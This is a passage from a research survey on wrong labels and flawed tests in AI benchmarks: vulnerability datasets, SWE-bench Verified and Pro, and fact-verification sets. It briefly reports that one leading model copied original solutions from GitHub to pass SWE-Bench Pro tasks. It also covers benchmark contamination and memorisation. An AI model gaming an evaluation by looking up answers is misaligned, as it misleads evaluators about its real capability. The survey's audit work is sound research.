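Four groups sampled functions labelled vulnerable and read the code, the commit and the vulnerability report to check each label. Croft and colleagues read 70 functions from each dataset, Risse and colleagues 100, and the other two groups 50 per sample. The table gives the percentage of labels that each group judged correct.

| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
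|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 54 | 25 | | 39 |
| Devign | 80 | | 24 | 47 |
| DiverseVul | | 60 | | 65 |
| PrimeVul | | | 86–92 | |

Croft and colleagues also examined D2A, whose labels come from the warnings of a program-analysis tool, and found that 71% of the labels were wrong. Later papers often quote a range of 20–71% inaccurate labels, which combines this figure with 20% for Devign and 46% for BigVul. The 71% figure for D2A does not measure the accuracy of labels from patches.

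All the audits found many wrong labels in BigVul, but their figures vary widely. Chen and colleagues' figure of 25% is the least certain, because they drew one sample of 50 from BigVul and two other datasets combined. The figures for Devign range from 24% to 80%, which is too wide a spread to be explained by chance. Risse and colleagues suggest the difference arose because Croft and colleagues included functions labelled safe, whose labels are more often right, but Croft and colleagues describe sampling only functions labelled vulnerable.

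The more likely reason, which Risse and colleagues also mention, is that the audits used different standards. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed lines were relevant to the reported vulnerability, and they counted doubtful cases as correct. Risse and colleagues asked whether the function was the source of the vulnerability, so a function that merely called the faulty one did not qualify. This is a problem of construct validity, because "vulnerable function" has no settled meaning and the share of wrong labels depends on which meaning the auditor adopts.

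The two raters in each of these audits disagreed fairly often. Before they discussed their differences, their Cohen's kappa was 0.63 in the audit by Croft and colleagues and 0.64 in the one by Risse and colleagues. Reading 300 functions took Risse and colleagues more than 150 hours.

### VulValidate: running the old code

Zhang and Chen's audit, published in October 2026, tests all 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul by running the code. An LLM agent, Claude Opus 5.0 in Claude Code, ran the tests, which took about 20 minutes per function and cost about $60,000 in total.

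For each function, the agent finds the fixing commit in the project's history and treats the version just before it as vulnerable. It rebuilds that version with the libraries and compiler it needs, and checks that the function in the dataset matches the original. It then studies the fix and writes a plan that states the suspected flaw, the conditions that would trigger it, and the kind of evidence that would reveal it. For memory errors, the evidence usually comes from a sanitizer, a tool that reports invalid reads and writes as a program runs.

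Next, the agent runs the program on an input designed to trigger the flaw, examines the result, and revises the input until the attack succeeds or it reaches a stopping condition. If the whole project will not build, it can extract the function and run it inside a small test program. The agent then runs the successful input, unchanged, on both the old version and the fixed one, and checks that the fault comes from the labelled function, not a neighbouring one. It packages the experiment so that others can repeat it.

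The Zstandard case took three rounds. In the first, the sanitizer reported an invalid write, but the agent's own test program had caused it, so the agent set the result aside. In the second, the agent searched for an output size at which the compressed data would exactly fill the buffer. In the third, it used an input of 40 records to push the next write past the end of the buffer. The old version wrote one byte past the 192-byte buffer, while the fixed version returned an error message. The agent confirmed the label of the function that made the write and rejected the other three labels.

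Each function gets one of four outcomes. "Confirmed" means that the agent triggered a real defect and traced it to the function. "Label correction" means that an attack reached the disputed code without causing a defect, and that the agent could explain from the source why the function was not at fault. This outcome also requires seven checks, including proof that the changed lines ran and that the tool could have detected the suspected flaw. "Attacked but undecided" covers attempts that settled nothing, and "not successfully measured" covers those that produced no usable run. The results after human review were:

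| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% (20,510) |
| Label correction | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 19.0% (6,819) |
| Attacked but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% (7,981) |
| Not successfully measured | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% (539) |
| Functions | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 | 35,849 |

The combined figures hide large differences between the datasets. If the audit's decisions are right, the share of correct labels is at least the share it confirmed and at most the share it did not correct, which is 40–57% for BigVul, 56–89% for DiverseVul and 92–99% for PrimeVul. BigVul's labels are unreliable even at the top of its range, and PrimeVul's stricter rules worked. The reliability of DiverseVul's labels remains fairly uncertain, though the two manual estimates of 60% and 65% fall within the audit's range.

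### How far to trust the audit

No human looked at most of the agent's decisions. Zhang and Chen themselves reviewed a random sample of 581 confirmations and corrections without seeing the agent's decisions. They supported 90–92% of the confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 93–99% of the corrections. Of the 36 decisions they did not support, 12 were wrong and 24 lacked sufficient evidence.

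The review shows that the agent usually applied its criteria properly. It is weaker evidence that the criteria are right, because the reviewers helped write them. The reviewers also worked from the inputs and logs the agent had collected, so they could easily miss an attack the agent never tried.

Comparing the agent's labels with the earlier manual labels avoids both problems and shows lower agreement. The agent's labels have a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 on BigVul and 0.50 on DiverseVul with those of Risse and colleagues, and 0.36 with those of Croft and colleagues. The two human teams reached 0.55 with each other on the 70 BigVul functions they had both read, so the agent agrees with Risse and colleagues about as well as the two teams agree with each other.

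Of the BigVul functions that could be compared with the labels of Risse and colleagues, the agent confirmed 48 as vulnerable. Risse and colleagues had labeled 17 of those 48 secure, seven because they attributed the vulnerability to another function in the same commit and ten because they thought the commit was not a security fix. The agent uses a looser standard, confirming a function if it can trace any security-relevant defect to it, even if the defect is not the reported one, it remains after the fix, or an attacker cannot reach it. By the stricter standard, the 40.5% confirmed in BigVul is probably too high.

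Corrections are harder to establish, since a failed attack does not prove that a function is safe. The seven checks exclude attacks that failed because the agent made little effort, but some errors got through. The reviewers found a memory overflow in both the old and the fixed version of one DiverseVul function that the agent had cleared. On DiverseVul, the published agreement figures imply that Risse and colleagues considered about 9 of 28 corrected functions vulnerable, whereas the blinded review supported 98% of such corrections.

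The agent ran only once per function, so it is unknown how often a second run would change the outcome. If a checker built on a similar Claude model is later tested against the corrected labels, it may make the same mistakes as the agent, since Kim and colleagues found that related models share mistakes. This risk is lower for confirmations, because a sanitizer's report does not depend on the model's judgment.

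The largest gap is in the functions labelled "non-vulnerable". Zhang and Chen audited only functions labelled vulnerable, and their final dataset takes over almost all of its 521,701 "non-vulnerable" functions without testing them. If 1% of those were vulnerable, there would be about 5,200 of them, a third as many as the 15,890 confirmed vulnerable functions. A checker that correctly flagged them would be scored as raising false alarms.

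### What the corrected labels did to the scores

Zhang and Chen tested five detectors, none of which is a general-purpose LLM that answers prompts. The only such model in the study is the auditor. Devign, ReVeal and DeepDFA are graph neural networks, which process a program as a network of connected operations. The first two share their names with datasets. LineVul and CodeT5 are language models pretrained on code and then trained further on the benchmark. Some papers call models of this type LLMs, but they are far smaller than the models behind current chatbots.

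The table gives the F1 of detectors trained on the original labels. The middle column is for the corrected test set without the relabelled functions, and the last column is for the same set with those functions included and labelled safe.

| Dataset | Detector | Original test set | Relabelled functions left out | Relabelled functions counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
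| | LineVul | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| | DeepDFA | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| | ReVeal | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| | Devign | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| DiverseVul | CodeT5 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| | LineVul | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| | Devign | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| | ReVeal | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| | DeepDFA | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

F1 fell for all five detectors on both datasets, but for different reasons. On BigVul, most of the fall for CodeT5 and LineVul comes from the relabelled functions. These models had learned to flag functions that patches had changed, whether or not the functions were faulty. CodeT5 flagged 83% of the BigVul functions labelled vulnerable. A perfect detector would have flagged at most 57%, because the audit implies that no more than that share of the labels are right. The correction also moved DeepDFA from third place to first, though Zhang and Chen reset its decision threshold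 for the corrected test and left CodeT5's unchanged.

On DiverseVul, relabelling functions had almost no effect on CodeT5's F1. The score fell because of other changes to the test set, mainly the removal of functions whose status the agent could not decide. According to the published accuracy, precision and recall, CodeT5 caught about 44% of vulnerable functions before the changes and 45% after them, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 7.6%. But the share of vulnerable functions in the test set dropped from about 5.7% to 3.3%, which lowered precision and therefore F1. The lower F1 is thus poor evidence that wrong labels had inflated the original score.

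Retraining on corrected labels raised F1 above the values in the last column for four of the five detectors on each dataset. On BigVul, however, three of those gains became losses when the relabelled functions were left out. Each result comes from a single training run.

A prompted LLM would probably be affected in the opposite direction. It has not been trained on BigVul's labels, so it is less likely to repeat their errors, and an LLM that judged every function perfectly would appear to miss at least 43% of the functions labeled vulnerable. Low scores on BigVul are therefore weak evidence that LLMs lack ability. PrimeVul's labels are accurate enough to make a low score more informative. Ding and colleagues found that GPT-4 did no better than chance on PrimeVul at telling vulnerable functions from their repaired versions, though GPT-4 is now several generations old and was shown only the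 function.

Ding and colleagues also report a larger drop for StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, whose F1 fell from 68% on BigVul to 3% on PrimeVul. Better labels explain only part of the difference, because PrimeVul also removes duplicates, tests on later code than it trains on, and has a smaller share of vulnerable functions.

### Contamination

Duplicates are a simple form of contamination. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's usual test set also appear in its training set. The effect of duplicates on scores varies. When Croft and colleagues removed near-copies from the test data, LineVul's results on BigVul barely changed, but its overall score on Devign fell by 14%.

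Evertz, Risse and colleagues measured the effect of leakage directly in *Chasing Shadows*. They trained CodeT5+, another small code model, on Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, then trained further copies with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the test set mixed into the training data. Leaking 20% raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 continued to rise almost linearly as the leaked share grew.

The experiment shows how much leakage can matter, but it probably overstates the effect on a large commercial model. CodeT5+ was trained on the leaked functions ten times, with their labels and in the exact format of the test. A general model's training data is more likely to have included the code once, among a vast amount of other text, with the vulnerability report on a different page.

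Evertz and colleagues also tested seven LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for memorisation. They took 100 PrimeVul functions and 100 commit messages, gave each model the first half of each, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of them, even approximately. Word-for-word memorisation is therefore unlikely in those models, but a model could still have learned that a certain function once had an overflow without being able to reproduce its code.

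*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser et al., ASE 2025) compares LLM performance on 100 known vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects with performance on 35 from Teamscale, a commercial program whose private source code no model could have seen. Five LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received the files that the eventual fix changed and had to name the vulnerable methods (Java's term for functions). On the private code, F1 was about 20 points lower on average, and precision fell from 56% to 34%. The drop in precision was statistically significant for four of the five models.

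Either contamination or a harder set of vulnerabilities would explain these results. All 35 private cases come from one system, which Dozono and colleagues acknowledge may be unusual. The mix of flaws also differed between the public and private cases. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.45 on access-control flaws but rose slightly on injection flaws, where an attacker slips commands into the program's input. If familiarity with public code fully explained the results, F1 should have fallen on injection flaws too, although only ten private cases were of that type.

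The labels have the same weakness as BigVul's. Dozono and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named any method that the fix had changed, so a commit with many incidental edits gave the checker more ways to be marked correct. They also counted a report of a real flaw elsewhere in the files as a false alarm.

They also split the open-source cases by date, because a model should do worse on vulnerabilities published after its training data ends. All five models had a lower F1 on the 19 cases from 2023 onwards, but the difference was significant only for o3-mini. A recent date is an imperfect safeguard because the vulnerable code may be years older than the report. Newly collected benchmarks, such as the one used to evaluate the code-auditing system CREED, reduce the risk of leaked answers, but their labels still need checking.

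## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: what later audits found

SWE-bench takes its tests from past fixes, much as vulnerability benchmarks take their labels from them. Each task in this 2023 benchmark starts from a resolved "issue", a bug report or feature request, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes meant to solve the problem. The evaluators then run the project's own tests, which the agent never sees. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they show whether the patch solves the problem. The others passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether the patch broke anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes all the tests.

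SWE-bench was built to rate agents that write code, but researchers also use its test results as reference labels for checkers. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) examined whether Claude Opus 4.5 could judge patches without running them. The model was given 200 patches by one coding agent, half of which had passed the tests, and asked whether each was equivalent to the original fix. Its verdicts matched the test results 93% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the best of three patches for each task, and again used the tests to score its choices.

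Evaluators who judge patches by test results count a miss when a checker correctly accepts a sound patch that the tests reject, and a false alarm when it correctly rejects a faulty patch that passes the tests.

### How 500 tasks became "Verified"

Developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject other good fixes. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, describes a function that ignores one of its settings. The test requires the function to give a warning in the exact words that the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see.

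OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove tasks with vague issues or tests that reject valid solutions. Working with SWE-bench's creators, OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers, and three of them independently rated each of 1,699 tasks for both problems on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three rated either problem 2 or 3, or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540, from which OpenAI chose 500.

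The rule was strict, but it mostly covered tests that reject good patches. Reviewers rated that problem on a scale, but they could report tests that accept bad patches only in a free-text field. "Verified" therefore meant that three people had looked at a task and none had seen a serious obstacle to solving it, and a patch could still pass the tests without being correct.

### The February 2026 audit

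By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were to blame, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. Another team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) reports that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had material flaws.

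In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that are missing from the issue. One test for pylint, a program that checks Python code, imports a function called "get_annotation", so a patch that gives the function any other name fails. In another 26, the tests covered features beyond those described in the issue. The tests for one task in sympy, an algebra library, come from a change that resolved three issues, but the agent is given only one of them. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

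The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 kept failing them, and tests that reject good patches are one cause of failure, so flawed tasks are probably overrepresented. The 82 tasks judged flawed make up 16.4% of all 500. If the engineers judged correctly, this is a lower bound, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. If one in twenty of those were also flawed, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 20%.

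The selection also affected which flaws the engineers could find. Models tend to pass tasks that have lax tests, so few such tasks would have been among the 138. The audit is therefore poor evidence of how often the tests accept faulty patches.

### Estimates for all 500 tasks

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the issue and tests for every task in Verified. For 117 tasks (23%), both models concluded that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. On a separate set of tasks with known answers, both models reached this conclusion for 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. Correcting for these error rates leaves the estimate at about 23%, but the known cases were clear ones, and the models may do worse on borderline tasks.

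To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them. The loosened tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept the original fix. 61% of the patches now passed. Some of those are probably wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches pass. When they had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

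In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong patches that the original tests had accepted. They used language models to write extra tests, some aimed at plausible but wrong patches, and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed. The extra tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

In one task, the web framework Django has to pass a password to another program, which accepts only text. Twenty-five patches failed to convert passwords stored in another form, such as a number, and the original test missed this because it tried only text. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords, so it is hard to say whether the patches are wrong or the new test is too strict. Estimates of how many tasks have insufficient tests also vary greatly with the method. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to strengthen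 the tests, identified only 26 such tasks in Verified, whereas Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for half of the 500.

These results change how Ugare and Chandra's 93% should be read. Their patches came from live-SWE-agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, and Yu and colleagues tested what appears to be the same combination. The extra tests lowered its score from 77.4% to 65.4%, rejecting about 16% of the patches that had passed. Under the original tests, it had failed 113 of the 500 tasks. A leading agent typically gains 45 tasks with Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests, which would be 40% of those failures. If both estimates were right and applied to Ugare and Chandra's sample, about 28% of the labels would be wrong, and a checker that judged every patch correctly would score only 72%. Both estimates are probably too high, but even half as many errors would limit a perfect checker to 86%.

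Claude Opus 4.5 could score higher than that because it had read the tests. Ugare and Chandra gave it the original fix and the tests, then asked it to predict whether a patch would get the same test results as the fix. The 93% is a fair measure of that skill, which is useful for avoiding slow test runs while training a model. Ugare and Chandra also suggest using the method for code review, but the 93% is much weaker evidence that the model can tell whether a patch is right, which is what code review requires.

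### Models that knew the answers

OpenAI's February audit also looked for contamination. For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns to elicit what they had memorized. Each model reproduced the original fix or details of the issue word for word on some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only the task ID. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published examples but did not report how often contamination occurred, so its effect on scores is unknown.

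Contamination matters more when the tests are flawed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned about the setting from a later version of Django. A checker that had learned the same thing might wrongly reject a correct patch that lacks the setting, and because the patch would also fail the tests, the rejection would be scored as correct.

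### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had tried to prevent the faults found in Verified. People rewrote each task description, listed requirements based on the tests, named the functions the tests expected, and dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad. Deng and colleagues called all 1,865 tasks "human-verified" and released 731 of them publicly.

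OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for closer review. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways:

| Review | How it worked | Tasks judged broken | Share of the 731 |
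|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | AI agents inspected each project and ran its tests; a researcher made the final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
| Engineers | Five software engineers reviewed each task | 249 | 34.1% |

These percentages are shares of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for Verified. They may still be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

OpenAI also reports that, where the agents had assigned a category of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it in 74% of cases. This figure does not measure agreement on whether a task was broken, and it is not corrected for chance. The two reviews were not fully independent, since the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own opinion. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual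 tasks for either benchmark. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate Cohen's kappa.

### Broken tasks that models pass

Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 of the 731 tasks and fails 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken.

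Low-coverage tests, which check only part of what the task asks for, explain some of these passes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in the software project flipt that asks for a new cache. The tests cover only error handling, so a patch can pass even if its cache never stores or returns anything.

Lax tests are too rare to explain all of the passes. The agents considered them the main fault in 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers in 69 (9.4%). So at least 26 passes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', were on broken tasks with a different main fault. Some of these tasks may also have had lax tests, since the engineers often chose several labels for one task.

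A model can also pass an overly strict test if it makes the same choices as the original developers. It may guess them, infer them from the surrounding code or have memorized them. Some models looked up the answer. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the original solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of those once they blocked access. The 80.3% could therefore be too high or too low, and the share of broken tasks alone is not enough to tell which.

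### OpenAI's interest and the outside evidence

OpenAI audited benchmarks on which its own models compete. It chose which Verified tasks to audit based on o3's failures, so its engineers were more likely to find flaws that had lowered OpenAI's own scores. It also stood to gain from Pro's retirement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 points on Pro in one index and between 64 and 84 on other tests. However, OpenAI had helped build Verified and had recommended Pro, so both audits were embarrassing for it.

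Outside reviews support the finding that many tasks are flawed. The LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after OpenAI recommended Pro. Its author audited 100 random tasks, partly with Claude's help, and complained that many tests barely checked the requested feature. In one flipt task, the tests pass only if the operator "is not one of" behaves like "is one of", so a correct patch fails. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the public Pro tasks for overly strict tests alone, but they couldn't measure how often they flagged sound tasks by mistake because they had no Pro tasks known to be sound.

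Dan and colleagues, of Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). Of these, 212 had faults in the instructions or tests. They make up 29% of the public set, close to OpenAI's estimate. The 66% figure is more than twice that estimate because it also includes 247 tasks that mainly had problems with the grading software or the computing environment, and 21 in a miscellaneous category.

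A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, checked a rewritten instruction by writing a patch from it. Dan and colleagues kept the rewrite only if that patch passed the tests. This is better evidence than another round of ratings because the original fix could not influence the engineer. A pass shows that at least one sensible reading of the instruction leads to a passing patch, though other readings may not.

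Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, so very few can still be impossible to pass. It is less certain that the passing patches are correct, because Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks with insufficient tests but wrote almost no new tests. Yu and colleagues had earlier been able to strengthen the tests on a sample of Pro tasks about as often as on Verified.

### What "verified" can promise

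Calling a benchmark "verified" means at most that certain people looked for certain faults by a certain method. SWE-bench Verified's reviewers spent little effort on lax tests. Their main concern was overly strict tests, but even there, three reviewers per task missed many problems that later audits found. Stronger models helped expose these problems by writing valid patches that the tests rejected and by doing much of the auditing, as they did for the vulnerability labels.

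The description can also stay in use after the evidence no longer supports it. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model report published the month after OpenAI's withdrawal, still calls Pro's tasks "human-verified". Moving to another benchmark does not remove the problem either. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, replaced Pro with a benchmark called DeepSWE in June 2026. *TestJack* (2026) classifies the instructions for 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (25.7%) as underspecified.

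Ganhotra argues that every published score should come with audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Evaluators of checkers could already report that second score for Verified, because Aggarwal and Hu have released their data on it. For example, Ugare and Chandra could recalculate their 93% without the 117 flagged tasks.

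## Verifying facts: wrong labels, ambiguous items and changed rankings

A fact verifier is a checker that reads a document and a statement and decides whether the document supports the statement. Unlike the correctness of a software patch, this judgment cannot be settled by running tests, so people read both texts and assign the reference labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) pooled items from 14 fact-verification benchmarks, searched them for bad labels, and measured how the ranking of the checkers changed after the clean-up.

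Eleven of the benchmarks came from LLM-AggreFact, a collection that covers summaries, answers to questions and claims written by people. The others were SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that require facts from several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (claims about tables and other complex material). Seo and colleagues first used a language model to discard about 42% of the statements because they could not be checked as written, such as a sentence about "this" that didn't say what "this" was. They also dropped statements that nearly copied the document and took equal numbers of "attributable" (supported) and "not attributable" items, which left 1,749 in total.

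### How the audit worked

Seo and colleagues used models to decide which items people should annotate. Each item took about four minutes, so annotating all of them would have taken each person about 117 hours.

Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) gave a verdict and an explanation for every item. On 40% of the items, at least one verdict contradicted the label. Three LLM judges, all GPT-4o-mini with different instructions, then assessed the explanations. One checked whether the explanation covered every part of the statement, another whether the reasoning led to the verdict, and the third whether each step was sound. If any judge found a fault, the item kept its original label and no person looked at it.

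Five of the paper's authors annotated the remaining 344 items, with two annotators per item. Each annotator judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If both found the reasoning correct and not debatable, the item counted as mislabelled. If both found it incorrect and not debatable, the item counted as a model error. All other items counted as ambiguous.

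Seo and colleagues found 117 mislabelled items (6.7% of the 1,749), 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%) and 68 model errors. So when a model contradicted a label and its explanation satisfied the judges, the model was clearly wrong only one time in five. Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 labels and split the items into two sets, GrayFacts for the ambiguous ones and ClearFacts for the other 1,590. They warn that the combined 16% of mislabelled and ambiguous items does not apply to the original benchmarks, because the items were filtered and balanced beforehand.

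### Four kinds of ambiguity

An ambiguous item is one for which more than one label is reasonable. Seo and colleagues sorted theirs by main cause:

- **Contextual (38%).** The document leaves something out. It may give only a person's surname, for example, while the statement gives the full name.
- **Linguistic (30%).** The wording has more than one reading. After the bookmaker Paddy Power deleted an offensive tweet, a spokesperson said it was a joke and "no offense was meant". The statement says that the company apologised.
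- **Knowledge-level (20%).** The verdict depends on a fact from outside the document. One item requires the reader to know that "United" and "Red Devils" are the same football club.
- **Numerical (10%).** The verdict depends on how much rounding is acceptable, as when a document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1,000.

The last few items fit none of these. A clear rule could have settled some of the cases, since a benchmark can state whether it allows common knowledge and rounding. The 14 benchmarks had different rules, and pooling the benchmarks mixed those rules.

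### The effect on the ranking

Seo and colleagues ranked nine checkers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "attributable" and "not attributable". They left out the four models they had used to select the items. Eight of the checkers were general LLMs, and the other was MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to verify facts.

| Checker | Original labels | Rank | ClearFacts | Rank | Gain |
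|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 | 10.0 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 | 7.8 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 | 12.7 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 | 12.1 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 | 12.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 7 | 79.5 | 7 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 8 | 78.1 | 8 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 9 | 67.2 | 9 | 8.2 |

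MiniCheck fell from second to fifth, and the other eight stayed in the same order. Its exact new rank means little, because with 1,590 items a difference of about a point could be chance. But its fall relative to o1, from 0.7 points ahead to 4.2 points behind, is too large to be chance.

Removing the ambiguous items and correcting the wrong labels both improved o1's score relative to MiniCheck's. If macro F1 is treated as accuracy, the published scores imply that MiniCheck matched the original label on roughly 57 of the 159 ambiguous items, and o1 on roughly 15. Removing those items alone would have put o1 about two points ahead. The corrected labels account for the rest of the gap.

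The result also depends on the mix of benchmarks. According to the paper's appendix, MiniCheck still beat o1 on the LLM-AggreFact items after the clean-up, by 86.7 to 85.4. (A table in the main text gives MiniCheck 82.0 on these items, but the scores for the individual datasets fit the higher figure.) MiniCheck lost mainly on CoverBench, where it scored 60.0 and o1 scored 81.9. This evidence gives little reason to prefer o1 for checking summaries of news articles.

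### Do reference errors cancel out?

For *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini write reference answers to 57,750 engineering questions. Three LLM judges then scored the answers of seven other models against them. Naser and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has verified the reference answers, but they argue that errors in them "affect all models equally and therefore do not distort rankings".

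For a checker with two possible verdicts, the algebra from the first section shows when this is true. A checker with true accuracy *a* scores *a* − *e* + 2*j*, where *e* is the share of wrong labels and *j* is the share of items on which the checker repeats the wrong label. Every checker faces the same *e*, so it cancels when two scores are compared:

difference in scores = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) + 2(*j*₁ − *j*₂)

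Wrong labels do not change the ranking of checkers if all the checkers repeat them equally often, or if the checkers differ much more in accuracy than in how often they repeat them. The ranking also holds if the checkers' errors are independent of the label errors and fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Otherwise, a less accurate checker can rank higher. For example, if 6.7% of the labels are wrong, a checker with a true accuracy of 0.85 that repeats a tenth of the wrong labels scores 0.80, while one with a true accuracy of 0.82 that repeats half of them scores 0.82.

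Correcting labels sometimes leaves rankings unchanged. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* found this for two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. However, larger models repeated systematic label errors more than smaller ones did, and the difference grew with the share of mislabelled images. Even when the order stays the same, the effect on accuracy can vary considerably. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of the items it examined from two logic benchmarks, and correcting them raised LLM accuracy by 11 to 23 points.

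The argument fails most clearly in an earlier audit by Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* They examined 160 items from each of four factual-consistency datasets and estimated that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong. After correction, GPT-4 rose from third to first of nine models, and a smaller model, DeBERTa-v3, fell from second to eighth. Nahum and colleagues had trained DeBERTa-v3 on other items from the same datasets with the original labels, so it could learn the annotators' mistakes along with the task, much as CodeT5 did on BigVul. Training on flawed labels isn't always so damaging, since a second model with the same training fell only from first to second.

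MiniCheck had different training data, and it more likely fell because it is stricter than most of the LLMs. It called 56% of the ambiguous items attributable, whereas o1 called 86% attributable. Most of the labels that Seo and colleagues corrected or removed were "not attributable", so a strict checker had matched more of them.

Naser and colleagues also defend their reference answers by pointing out that the strongest models scored 3 or less out of 5 on only 1.7% of the questions. They treat this figure as an upper limit on the share of fabricated reference answers, but it is one only if strong models never made the same mistake as GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5, from the same company, finished first, and any mistakes it shares with GPT-5 Mini would have counted in its favour. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts check a sample, which would be much better evidence.

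### What an audit guided by disagreement can find

The idea of using checkers to find bad labels predates Seo and colleagues' audit. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five fact verifiers on LLM-AggreFact and assumed for their analysis that its labels were accurate. They suggested that a strong checker's disagreements with the labels could help identify doubtful ones.

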